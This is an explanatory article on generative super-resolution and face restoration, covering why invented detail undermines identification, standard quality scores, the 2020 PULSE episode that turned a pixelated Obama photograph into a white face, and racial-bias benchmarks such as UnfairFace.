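# Generative super-resolution of faces and objects: whether it can be trusted in identification, and how to measure its reliability

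## How generative super-resolution adds detail, and what identification requires

Generative super-resolution turns a small or blurred picture into a larger, sharp one by adding detail that a model has learned from other images. Researchers call this face restoration when the picture shows a face that is also blurred, noisy or compressed. Interpolation, usually bicubic, is the older way to enlarge a picture and only blends neighbouring pixels. A sharp and natural result may be enough for a family photograph or an old film, but identification requires the picture to show the person or object that was in front of the camera. A realistic face can easily be that of someone else or of no real person.

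Surveillance was an early reason to enlarge faces, because its cameras cover a wide view from a distance and faces appear tiny. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged faces as small as 12 by 16 pixels eight times in each direction, from 192 pixels to 12,288. Each input pixel fixes the average brightness of a block of 64 output pixels, but not how brightness varies within the block. A great many sharp faces therefore shrink to exactly the same small image, and that image alone isn't enough to tell which of them was photographed.

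### Why some methods blur and others invent

Suppose a camera averages two neighbouring points of a scene into one pixel and records a grey value of 100 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The scene was either (200, 0), bright on the left, or (0, 200), bright on the right, and both are equally likely. A program has to guess the two original values. The usual penalty for a wrong guess is the squared error, which is the difference between the guess and the true value at each pixel, multiplied by itself.

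| Guess | Error per pixel if the scene was (200, 0) | Error per pixel if the scene was (0, 200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| (200, 0) | 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| (0, 200) | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The flat grey guess is never right, but its average squared error is half that of either sharp guess, so a program trained to minimise squared error will learn to give the grey answer every time. Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, used a similar two-pixel problem to illustrate that the best answer under squared error is the mean of all plausible images, which may itself be quite implausible. In a face, for example, averaging every possible set of eyelashes produces a blur.

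A generative method is designed to avoid the smudge, so it has to output one of the sharp patterns. In the example it will be wrong half the time, and nothing in its output will show when. The downscaling check, which shrinks the output and compares it with the input, can't detect these errors, because all three guesses in the table shrink to 100. The check only catches outputs that contradict the input, so passing it doesn't confirm details that the input leaves open.

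In real images, the possible patterns are rarely equally likely, and the training data determines which one the program treats as likelier. If nine in ten training images were bright on the left, a program that always picked the likeliest pattern would answer (200, 0) and be right nine times in ten, but it would be wrong whenever the scene was bright on the right. This matters for identification because the features that distinguish a person tend to be uncommon.

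Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) measured the trade-off between accuracy and realism in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*. They shrank 100 photographs by a factor of four, enlarged them again by several methods, and asked 26 people to rate the results from 1 to 5. Their network trained to minimize squared error came closest to the originals pixel by pixel, but its average rating was 2.29. Their generative network, SRGAN, was further from the originals than bicubic interpolation, yet its average rating was 3.56. Interpolation got 1.47 and the original photographs 4.46. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) treats this trade-off as a general one.

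### The main families of method

Baker and Kanade's program already had the essential parts of generative super-resolution. For each pixel of the enlarged face, it searched a collection of aligned face photographs for the one that looked most similar at that spot when shrunk, and copied how brightness changed there. It then solved for an image that had those changes and matched the input when shrunk. The result was closer to the true image than interpolation for faces, but further from it for a set of miscellaneous images, mostly outdoor scenes, because the program had only faces to copy from. Baker and Kanade called the added pixels "hallucinated", a term still in use.

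Later methods replaced the copying with neural networks. SRGAN is an adversarial method, in which developers train two networks against each other. One produces enlarged images, the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and the first improves by producing images that the second classifies as real. This process can make an eyebrow look realistic, but it doesn't check whether the eyebrow matches the person's own. Developers therefore add a second penalty during training for differences from the true image.

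Latent search starts from an already trained face generator, a network that turns any list of numbers from a certain range into a realistic face. The program adjusts the numbers until the generated face, once shrunk, matches the low-resolution input. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known version of this approach.

Codebook methods build a face from a limited set of learned parts, called a codebook. *Towards Robust Blind Face Restoration with Codebook Lookup Transformer* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, CodeFormer. Its codebook holds 1,024 codes, each a list of 256 numbers that a decoder can turn into a patch of sharp face. The program divides a face of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 positions, predicts from the whole degraded face which code belongs at each position, and decodes the result. A setting from 0 to 1 lets the user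 choose how much of the original input to mix back in. Zhou and colleagues recommend a low setting for badly damaged inputs, because the damage would otherwise carry over into the output. With this approach, more of the face comes from the codebook when the camera has recorded less detail.

Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided at each step by the small image. In *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021) used a diffusion model called SR3 to enlarge faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128. They showed 50 people the small input between the real photograph and the SR3 version, and asked which was the better high-quality version of it. People chose the SR3 version close to half the time, as they would by guessing. They chose the outputs of adversarial and latent-search methods at most 34% of the time. When downscaled,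 the outputs of SR3 and of a network trained on squared error, which produces blurry images, both matched the input almost perfectly, so the downscaling check could not distinguish the two models.

Saharia and colleagues also report two failures that matter for identification. SR3 smoothed the skin and left out moles, pimples and piercings present in the real photographs. It also gave nearly the same face on every run, although a diffusion model should in principle give a different plausible face each time. Someone who ran it ten times and got ten matching faces might take the agreement for confirmation, when it reflects only the model's tendency to produce similar outputs. The team advised against any real-world use until researchers had understood and reduced such biases.

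Newer systems produce better-looking images, but they still don't recover the missing information. *FaceMe* (2025) reviews adversarial, codebook and diffusion restorers and finds that the restored identity often differs from the real one. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) describes the same weakness in severely degraded faces. *ReBridge-Flow* (2026) compares five restorers based on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and all five did worse on celebrity faces at eightfold enlargement than at fourfold.

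People can now also sharpen a blurry face by uploading it to a general-purpose image editor and typing a request, and most members of the public will probably do it this way. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) points out that such editors treat restoration as conditional image generation, which makes them flexible but less predictable as restorers. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) provides some evidence on how well editors preserve a face during other edits. It covers about a million images with edits to features such as hair and pose. On one of its two sets of celebrity photographs, even the best editor lowered the face similarity score by 22% on average. That figure does not carry over directly to restoration, but it gives reason to test such tools before trusting them with a face.

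### Several real frames, or one frame and a guess

Police and television dramas both speak of "enhancing" footage, a word that covers two different operations. Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* that software can combine several frames of the same subject, trading resolution in time for resolution in space. The other operation works from a single picture, which is often the only usable one.

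Extra frames can help by measuring detail that a generative model could only guess. In the two-pixel example, suppose the camera shifts slightly before the next frame, so that its large pixel now covers the right-hand point of the scene and a neighbouring point known to be black. If the new reading is 0, the scene was (200, 0), and if it is 100, the scene was (0, 200).

This works within limits. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), Baker and Kanade proved that the requirement to match the input frames provides less and less useful information as the magnification grows. At high magnification the result stays too smooth, however many frames are used. They got past this limit by recognising facial features and filling them in, which again relies on learned detail. In *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion* (2025), Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues agree that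 methods relying on measurement have mostly achieved small gains, and show that very precise knowledge of the camera's motion can extend them. Footage from a bystander's phone or a shop camera seldom comes with such precise motion data. Many generative tools also accept video, so the number of frames is not enough to determine where a detail came from.

### What the standard quality scores measure

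Developers usually report a handful of scores, and none of them was designed to tell whether a face is still the same person's.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and higher values are better. In the two-pixel example, the grey guess comes to 8.1 decibels and the average error of the sharp guesses comes to 5.1, so the blur scores better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. It follows human judgement better than PSNR does, though Ledig and colleagues found that neither captured what their raters saw. LPIPS passes the two images through a neural network trained on photographs and measures how far apart the network's internal descriptions of them are. Lower values are better.

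These three scores need the ground truth, the real high-resolution image. No-reference scores such as MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA estimate image quality from the output alone, so a sharp portrait of the wrong person can get an excellent score.

Recent work tries to score invented detail directly. *Hallucination Score* (2025) classifies errors such as feathers added to a stone and garbled lettering, which may change the meaning of an image while altering few pixels. *VHA* (2026) uses a model that can read images to answer questions about both the output and the real photograph, then counts the discrepancies. This is closer to what an investigator would want to know, but it requires the real photograph, which an investigator who needs the enlargement does not have.

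### How face recognition compares two faces

A face recognition system turns each face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Its developers train it on many photographs of many people until embeddings of the same person point in nearly the same direction and embeddings of different people do not. The similarity score of two faces is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which ranges from -1 to 1. In a one-to-one comparison, the system accepts the pair as the same person if the score is above a chosen threshold.

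A face comparison can produce a false match, which accepts two different people as one, or a false non-match, which rejects two pictures of the same person. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A score of 0.6 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same system gives to known pairs of similar quality. It does not mean there is a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person.

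In a search, the system compares one probe, the picture of the unknown person, with a gallery of known faces and returns the closest as a list of candidates. A larger gallery produces more false matches at the same threshold. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search through 49 million pictures that do not include the right person would produce about 49 false matches.

The first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a face recognition search involved a Michigan gallery of roughly that size. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case from court documents. An analyst rated the surveillance still of a thief as poor but submitted it anyway. Two recognition programs returned 243 candidates each. An expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was innocent, was ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery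 but appeared on neither list. The analyst picked out Williams and noted several matching features.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes, but they may not when faces are very small. Merino and colleagues gave 100 people pairs of mugshots, one sharp and one reduced in size. With 10 pixels between the pupils, people were right 50.7% of the time, but their average confidence was 77%. With 5 pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time, and their average confidence was still 70.7%.

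### Three uses of an enhanced face

Restoration could make that overconfidence worse. Baker and Kanade wrote of their method that "no new information has been added", but in the same passage they said one advantage was that people shown the enlarged face would be much more confident about whether they had seen the person before. Whether this confidence helps depends on how the picture is used.

One use of a super-resolved image is to show it to the public, on a poster or online, in the hope that somebody recognises the face. Viewers compare it with their memory of people they know, and usually never see the low-resolution original. The image succeeds if people who know the right person recognise them and nobody mistakes the face for someone else's. It can fail because a identifying mark such as a scar is missing, or because an invented likeness leads viewers to report the wrong person.

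An investigator may instead use the output as a search probe. Restoration then helps if the true mate, the gallery picture of the same person, ranks higher than it would with the direct-feed baseline, which is the original small face merely resized. Whether the restored face convinces a human viewer doesn't matter. Baker and Kanade thought that in theory a recognition program could do as well on the small image as on the enlarged one. In practice, a program trained on sharp faces may perform badly on a tiny blurred one, so restoration could help the search without adding any information about the person. It could equally move the embedding towards a stranger. Only a test with known identities can show which happens, and the test must use faces that were small or blurred when the camera captured them. Developers commonly train and test on good photographs that they have shrunk and blurred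 by computer, and this degradation is more orderly than that in real footage.

Evidence is the most demanding use of super-resolution, because an examiner or a court may rely on a single feature, such as the shape of an ear, a mark on the cheek or one character on a number plate. Even if a method gets most faces right, the ear in a particular image may be wrong. When they introduced SRGAN, Ledig and colleagues cautioned that methods which hallucinate finer detail might be less suited to medical applications or surveillance.

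## The pixelated photograph of Barack Obama that became a white man's face

On 19 June 2020 the programmer Denis Malimonov released Face Depixelizer, a free online tool that turned a heavily pixelated face into a sharp portrait. It ran on PULSE, the latent-search program that Menon and colleagues at Duke University were presenting at a computer vision conference that week. Tweets collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, show that a day later someone posted a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama next to the tool's output, a white man's face. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) describes the face as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair.

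Other people soon got similar results. Vice reported that pixelated pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez came out as white women. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning researcher, ran PULSE without Malimonov's tool, and it produced Caucasian-looking faces from pictures of Ness and Ocasio-Cortez. Sachit Menon, who is Indian and one of PULSE's two lead authors, told The Register that when the team tried the program on Menon's own face, "a lot of the times it would make me white".

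Ness told Vice that the Obama example was so striking because viewers could see who it was in the pixelated version. Someone who saw only the sharpened image could not have named him. This detail of the episode matters most for identification, because it shows that sharpening can destroy a likeness that the small image still had. Obama's face is unusually famous, so the example doesn't show that people can generally recognise a face from so few pixels.

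### How PULSE searched for a face

PULSE takes its artificial faces from StyleGAN, an adversarial generator that Nvidia developed in 2018. Nvidia trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a small change in the numbers gives a slightly different face.

The search begins with a random list and adjusts it step by step to reduce the mismatch between the shrunken face and the input. Menon and colleagues ran 100 such steps per image, which took about five seconds on one graphics processor. They call the mismatch the downscaling loss:

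downscaling loss = ‖DS(G(z)) − x‖ₚᵖ

Here x is the small input, z is the list of numbers, G(z) is the face that StyleGAN makes from them, and DS is the shrinking operation. The bars mean that the program takes the absolute difference between the two small images at each pixel value, raises it to the power p, and adds up the results. With p = 2, this is the squared error. PULSE accepts a face if the loss is at most 0.001, without comparing the face to the true high-resolution photograph.

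The search also has to stay among lists that give realistic faces. Generators of this kind learn from random lists whose numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of 512 such numbers add up to about 512, so nearly all the lists lie close to the surface of a sphere with a radius of √512, or about 22.6, in a space of 512 dimensions. Menon and colleagues kept the search on that surface. Earlier researchers had tried to keep such searches realistic by penalising large numbers, but this pulls the list towards the centre, where random lists almost never fall.

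A single list of 512 numbers was too restrictive for the search to reliably find faces that matched the input when shrunk. StyleGAN normally feeds the same list to each of its 18 layers. The team let the 18 copies differ, with a penalty on the angles between them to keep them similar, so the search could adjust 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. This extra freedom improved the matches but added no information about the person.

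### What 768 numbers leave open

PULSE enlarged faces by up to 64 times in each direction, from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the input holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values and the output 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728. If shrinking averages each block of 64 by 64 pixels, the input gives 768 equations for about 3.1 million unknowns. That leaves 3,144,960 independent ways to change the large image without changing the small one.

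Suppose a block of cheek contains 4,096 pixels, and someone adds a mole that covers 100 of them and is 80 brightness levels darker than the skin. Brightening the other 3,996 pixels by about 2 levels out of 255, which nobody would notice, restores the average, so the downscaling loss is the same with or without the mole. PULSE used bicubic downscaling, which takes weighted averages over a slightly wider area, but similar adjustments work there.

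Skin colour is also ambiguous because a pixel records how much light reached the camera, so dark skin in bright light can give the same value as pale skin in shadow. A program that only matches pixel values can reproduce a dark cheek by generating a pale face in dim light.

Restricting the output to realistic faces rules out most of those 3.1-million-value images, which would look like noise, but many different faces remain. Duke University's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) presented this as a strength: PULSE could produce any number of lifelike faces from one blurred image, each looking subtly like a different person. The real person may not be among them, because StyleGAN can't generate every face. PetaPixel's *This AI Turns Pixel Faces Into ‘Photos’* (2020) shows that users fed in the heroes of the video games Doom and Wolfenstein and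 got photorealistic men, with nothing in the outputs to indicate that the inputs had no real face behind them.

PULSE searches for faces that pass the downscaling check, so every face it accepts will pass, whoever it resembles. Passing is therefore little evidence of whose face it is. The first public version of the code did not report "no image found" when the search ended without a match, so some of the faces that circulated in June 2020 may not have passed even this check.

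The PULSE team never offered the program for identification, and Duke's announcement ruled out that use before the conference. After the Obama picture spread, Menon and colleagues added a notice to their code repository that PULSE "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image". A model card, a standard summary of a system's uses and limits, now describes the face version as purely an art project. Malimonov was less consistent, saying in a tweet reproduced by PetaPixel that the tool would not restore the original face but could "help with the identification of facial features". That can't be right for fine features, because the input does not determine them.

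The model card also goes too far in the other direction when it claims that PULSE demonstrates the impossibility of face recognition from low-resolution images, on the grounds that visually distinct faces can all shrink to the same one. This does mean that a small image alone cannot determine a single sharp face. But recognition usually means choosing among known people, and a small image may fit one of them much better than the rest, as it did for those who recognised Obama.

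### What the ratings measured

PULSE had done very well by the standards of its field. Menon and colleagues asked 40 people to rate 1,440 images from 1 to 5, including real photographs, PULSE outputs, and enlargements by four other methods. Those methods included nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats each pixel, and two neural networks: FSRNet, which aims at pixel accuracy, and its adversarial version, FSRGAN. The ratings come from faces enlarged eightfold to 128 by 128 pixels, the maximum size for the rival networks. The team also reported PSNR and SSIM at eightfold enlargement. For the 64-fold faces it used NIQE, which scores how natural an image looks without comparing it to an original.

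| Image | Raters' score (higher is better) | PSNR in decibels (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 3.74 | n/a | n/a | 3.90 |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 | 0.66 | n/a |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 | 0.74 | n/a |
| Bicubic interpolation | 1.34 | 23.40 | 0.63 | 7.06 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.01 | 21.78 | 0.51 | 12.48 |

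The raters judged image quality, not likeness. On NIQE, PULSE's outputs scored better than the real photographs. NIQE therefore cannot measure resemblance to the person photographed, because no output can resemble the photograph more closely than the photograph itself.

PULSE scored lower than bicubic interpolation on PSNR and SSIM. The team put these figures in an appendix and argued that they have no meaningful implications for a method that doesn't aim at pixel accuracy. That is a fair point about realism, but these were the only scores that compared the output with the true face. They don't measure identity, and the evaluation had no face recognition test.

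In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020) tested whether PULSE preserved basic attributes. They generated artificial faces with StyleGAN2, Nvidia's successor to StyleGAN, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them with PULSE, and had software classify the faces before and after. The classified race changed for 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces. Among faces with glasses, 89.8% lost them, while only 0.3% of faces without glasses gained them. The classifiers also make mistakes, but they would have to be very poor to produce gaps this large. The results for glasses suggest that the problem extends beyond race to features less common in the training photographs.

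### The dispute over the cause

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in a tweet on 21 June that everyone looked white because the training dataset, FFHQ, contains mainly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun then listed other causes, including a model's design and how people deploy it, but maintained that in this case the bias clearly came from the data.

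The AI artist Mario Klingemann attributed the white face to PULSE's search. Using the same pixelated photograph of Obama and a StyleGAN model, he began the search from different random points and found more varied faces, including more non-white ones. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), he estimated that "probably millions of possible faces" would reduce to the same pixels, all equally correct. If StyleGAN could produce a suitable Black face and PULSE didn't find it, the training data can't be the whole explanation. However, Clark (2020) cautioned in *Import AI 202* that Klingemann had not used exactly the same components as PULSE.

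Menon and colleagues ran their own tests and added the results to a revised paper. They changed the radius of the sphere, in case StyleGAN's faces of people of colour lay away from the surface that PULSE searched. They also tried many random starts, in case such faces were on the surface but hard to reach. Neither change seemed to have an effect, though the paper gives no counts for either test. The second result appears to contradict Klingemann's, possibly because his search was less constrained. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search of StyleGAN can find more diverse faces, but say it can also find images of cats, which StyleGAN would never produce in normal use.

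PULSE's developers also checked whether it failed more often on some groups. They took 100 faces per group from FairFace, a set of photographs with a better balance of races, shrank them by a factor of 64 and ran PULSE five times on each. It found a matching face in 79.2% of runs for Black people, 83.4% for white people and 90.2% for Latino people, with the other groups between 87.0% and 87.4%. With 500 runs per group, the margin of error on the difference between Black and white faces is about five percentage points, so the gap of 4.2 could be chance. More importantly, these rates record only whether PULSE found some face that shrank to the input, so turning a Black woman into a white man counted as a success if he matched her pixels.

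Even by this generous measure, PULSE was less dependable than suggested by its first evaluation, which recorded no failures. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) describes a much larger run, in which the researchers gave PULSE 30,000 celebrity faces at 32 by 32 pixels and doubled the number of search steps. PULSE returned nothing for 7,908 of the faces, or 26%. Larger inputs have more values to match, which may explain part of the difference.

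The team concluded that PULSE inherited its bias from StyleGAN, citing a count in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. They had missed the problem because they tested PULSE on celebrity photographs, almost 90% of which show white people. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the failure to test for bias was astounding.

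*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) helps separate the effect of the training data from that of the generator. Annotators labelled 1,000 FFHQ photographs and found that 69% showed white people and 4% Black people. A later version of StyleGAN trained on FFHQ produced white and Black faces in about the same proportions as the photographs. But when the researchers moved its input numbers halfway towards the average, a common way to get better-looking faces, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to zero. Menon and colleagues don't describe using this technique, so it may not have affected the Obama picture. The result does show that the way a program uses a generator can remove a group that the generator is able to produce.

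In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) used cats and dogs for the clearest test of whether such errors come from the training data or the search method. They began with a calculation. Suppose 80 of every 100 animals are dogs and the rest are cats, and a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a certain blurred image. If a dog produces it with probability q, the 80 dogs produce it 80q times on average and the 20 cats produce it 20 × 2q = 40q times. Two thirds of these images therefore come from dogs, even though any one cat is more likely to produce the image than any one dog. A program that always picks the more likely animal will reconstruct every such cat as a dog.

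They then trained StyleGAN2 on animal photographs in different proportions and compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which picks an image at random according to how probable it is given the input. In the example above, it would pick a dog two times in three and a cat one time in three. These are the errors for inputs of 8 by 8 pixels:

| Training images | Search method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats | All errors |
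|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 111 |
| 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 129 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 124 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 | 165 |

LeCun and Klingemann were both partly right. Swapping the proportions in the training data reversed PULSE's errors, and changing the search while keeping the training data the same made the errors less one-sided. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) adds evidence from human faces, where PULSE and other methods matched the originals better across all races after training on balanced data. Jalal and colleagues also compared the two searches on Obama's picture, but they used a different generator for each, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the search.

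For identification, the last column of the table matters most. Posterior sampling spread the errors more evenly between cats and dogs, but it made more of them in total. Balanced data and a fairer search might have produced a Black man's face from Obama's picture, but it would still almost certainly not have been Obama's face. If the picture showed an unknown suspect, that mistake would be harder to notice than the white face that went viral.

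### What replaced latent search

PULSE is now mainly of historical interest. In *GLEAN*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2022) criticised latent search because it is slow, having to start afresh for every image, and because a short list of numbers can't hold a picture's layout well enough to reproduce it. Their program uses a network to extract features from the small image at several scales and feeds them into a pretrained generator, so the input guides the result directly and one pass is enough. GFPGAN, a widely used face restorer, also builds on StyleGAN2.

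Diffusion models have since become the favoured approach. *Robust ID-Specific Face Restoration via Alignment Learning* (2025) proposes giving them the person's identity as an extra input so that they don't change it. This may suit someone restoring family photos, but an investigator with an unknown face doesn't have that input. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Priors in Blind Face Restoration* (2025), diffusion restorers also generally do worse on real-world images, because the synthetic degradation used in training doesn't imitate real damage well enough.

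*The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between such programs. Most of the leading teams adapted large, general-purpose image generators, and several needed only one diffusion step. The organisers still recommended training on FFHQ, the set of photographs used to train the generator that made the Obama picture. They ranked the entries on no-reference scores and on how closely the outputs as a group resembled FFHQ faces. Two of the top four teams tuned their outputs directly to some of the no-reference scores.

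Unlike the original PULSE evaluation, the competition included an identity check. A face recognition system compared each output with the degraded input, and a team was disqualified if more than 10 of its 450 faces fell below a similarity threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for two of the five photograph collections and 0.5 or 0.6 for the others. This check can catch a restorer whose output differs greatly from its input, but it has the same weakness as the downscaling check, because it never compares the output with a sharp photograph of the person. One team that would have come fifth on image quality alone failed the check on 82 faces.

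## Skin tone and race in upsampled faces: the UnfairFace benchmark

The tests that followed the Obama picture mostly concerned PULSE, so they did not show whether other methods treat faces the same way. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues compared five methods of upsampling (enlargement). They trained each method on both an unbalanced and a balanced set of photographs and counted how often it changed a person's apparent race.

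### A deliberately unbalanced training set

CelebA and FFHQ, the usual training sets for face generators, have no race labels, so it is hard to study how their racial imbalance affects a program trained on them. FairFace has race labels and contains about 87,000 training photographs, spread roughly evenly over seven categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Laszkiewicz and colleagues drew about 20,000 of these photographs in the racial proportions found in CelebA and called the result UnfairFace. More than 80% are labelled White, and 0.05%, or about ten photographs, are labelled Southeast Asian.

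The team tested PULSE and posterior sampling, the random-draw method that Jalal and colleagues had compared with it. Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp) also uses a StyleGAN generator, but a trained network converts the small image directly into the generator's input numbers, without a search. Fair-pSp is trained with more even sampling of the groups and a penalty when a classifier assigns the output to the wrong group. DDRM is a diffusion model that needs only about 20 steps.

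The researchers shrank 200 photographs from each category to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged them to 128 by 128. A classifier then predicted the race of the face in each output. It is right for about 71% of FairFace photographs, so the researchers used only originals that it had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of outputs that received a different label from the original.

| Method | Trained on UnfairFace | Trained on FairFace |
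|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| Fair-pSp | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

The averages hide large differences between groups. The published fairness scores imply that DDRM trained on UnfairFace preserved the label of about nine in ten white faces, but only about two in ten of the others. The results of posterior sampling hardly depended on the training set, and its small improvement could be due to chance, but its outputs tended to be blurry. Even after balanced training, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis of equal treatment across groups for all five methods.

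Balance may not explain the whole improvement, because FairFace has more than four times as many photographs as UnfairFace. A balanced set of 20,000 photographs would have made a cleaner comparison. Some details remained difficult even after training on FairFace. Headscarves, for example, still came out blurred, although a witness might remember a headscarf first.

A further experiment tested what faces the methods generate when the input contains almost no information. The researchers averaged all the test faces in each category, shrank each average to 4 by 4 pixels, and generated 100 faces from each. After training on UnfairFace, about 97% of PULSE's outputs and 94% of DDRM's were labelled White, compared with 71% for posterior sampling. PULSE and DDRM therefore exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. After training on FairFace, DDRM and posterior sampling came close to an even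 split, except that they still produced too few Black faces. PULSE produced no White faces, and almost all its outputs were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. An even split is a debatable target, since an average of Black faces is presumably darker than an average of White ones, even at 16 pixels.

### Equal accuracy or proportional output

The benchmark's fairness scores build on definitions from Jalal and colleagues. Representation demographic parity requires equal accuracy across races, so a Black person's upsampled face must be as likely to look Black as a white person's is to look white. Conditional proportional representation requires the generated faces to match the racial mix of the people whose photos could have produced the low-resolution input. If 30% of those people are Black, 30% of the generated faces should be Black.

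The two can conflict. Suppose a camera photographs 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the images are too small to show anyone's group. The program has to treat all 100 images alike, so the only thing left to set is how often it outputs a face from group A.

| How often the program outputs an A face | A people shown as A | B people shown as B | Correct in total | B faces among the 100 outputs |
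|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Four times in five | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 | 20 |
| Half the time | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 | 50 |

Outputting an A face four times in five is proportional, because a fifth of the people and a fifth of the outputs belong to B. It gets 16 people wrong in each group, which is 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Outputting an A face half the time gives both groups the same accuracy, but it shows far too many B faces and gets only 50 people right. Always outputting an A face gives the highest overall accuracy.

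Jalal and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever one group makes up more than half the population and can't always be distinguished from the others in the inputs. No program can then both equalise accuracy across groups and keep their overall proportions right. The benchmark avoided the problem by testing equal numbers from seven groups, but the people in real footage may not be so evenly divided.

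Equal accuracy also depends on how people are grouped. If a program turns a South Asian woman into an East Asian woman, the result counts as correct if the category is "Asian" but wrong if South Asian and East Asian are separate categories. So a program that is equally accurate for white and Asian people will be less accurate for South Asian or East Asian people than for white people, unless it never confuses the two Asian groups. Posterior sampling avoids this problem because, in theory, it satisfies conditional proportional representation for every possible grouping without information about the groups, and the team proved that no other method does.

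Another advantage of random draws, according to Jalal and colleagues, is that users who dislike a result can run the program again until they get one that represents them. This makes sense for someone restoring their own portrait. But an investigator doesn't know what the person looked like, and could keep running the program until the face resembled a suspect.

Neither definition requires the output to look like the individual. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, give the example of a program that produces varied, realistic cats from blurred cats but the same dog from every blurred dog. It passes because it always gets the species right, yet it is useless for dogs. They propose comparing the full range of a group's restored images with that of its real ones. This would catch the repeated dog, but a program that swapped faces among members of a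 group could still pass. A fairness score can therefore reveal a serious fault but can't show that an output is reliable for identification.

### Why a few pixels don't settle skin tone

A single pixel isn't enough to tell pale skin in shadow from dark skin in bright light, and the camera's exposure makes this harder. Many cameras adjust exposure automatically, so a bright shop window behind a customer can make the face much darker in the recording.

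In a large photograph, people allow for the lighting by looking at the shadows, the background and the whites of the eyes. At 16 by 16 pixels, the white of an eye covers about a pixel at most and blends into the surrounding skin. The program has to assume some lighting, and a program trained mainly on white faces will tend to treat a dark pixel as shadow rather than dark skin.

Race labels are a poor way to study this problem because people in one category can have very different skin tones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reviews the case for measuring skin tone directly. The older Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. Its developers had mostly white populations in mind, and it represents darker skin badly. The Monk scale has ten tones based on how skin looks. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) trained a classifier to assign Monk tones to ordinary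 photographs, but describes the task as unsolved. Automatic estimates can also be biased. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), the estimator was least reliable for the lightest and darkest skin, and one of the darker tones had only four people.

Colour can also be measured without assigning categories. The CIELAB colour system gives each colour a lightness L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a value b* that runs from blue to yellow. The Individual Typology Angle combines them:

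ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

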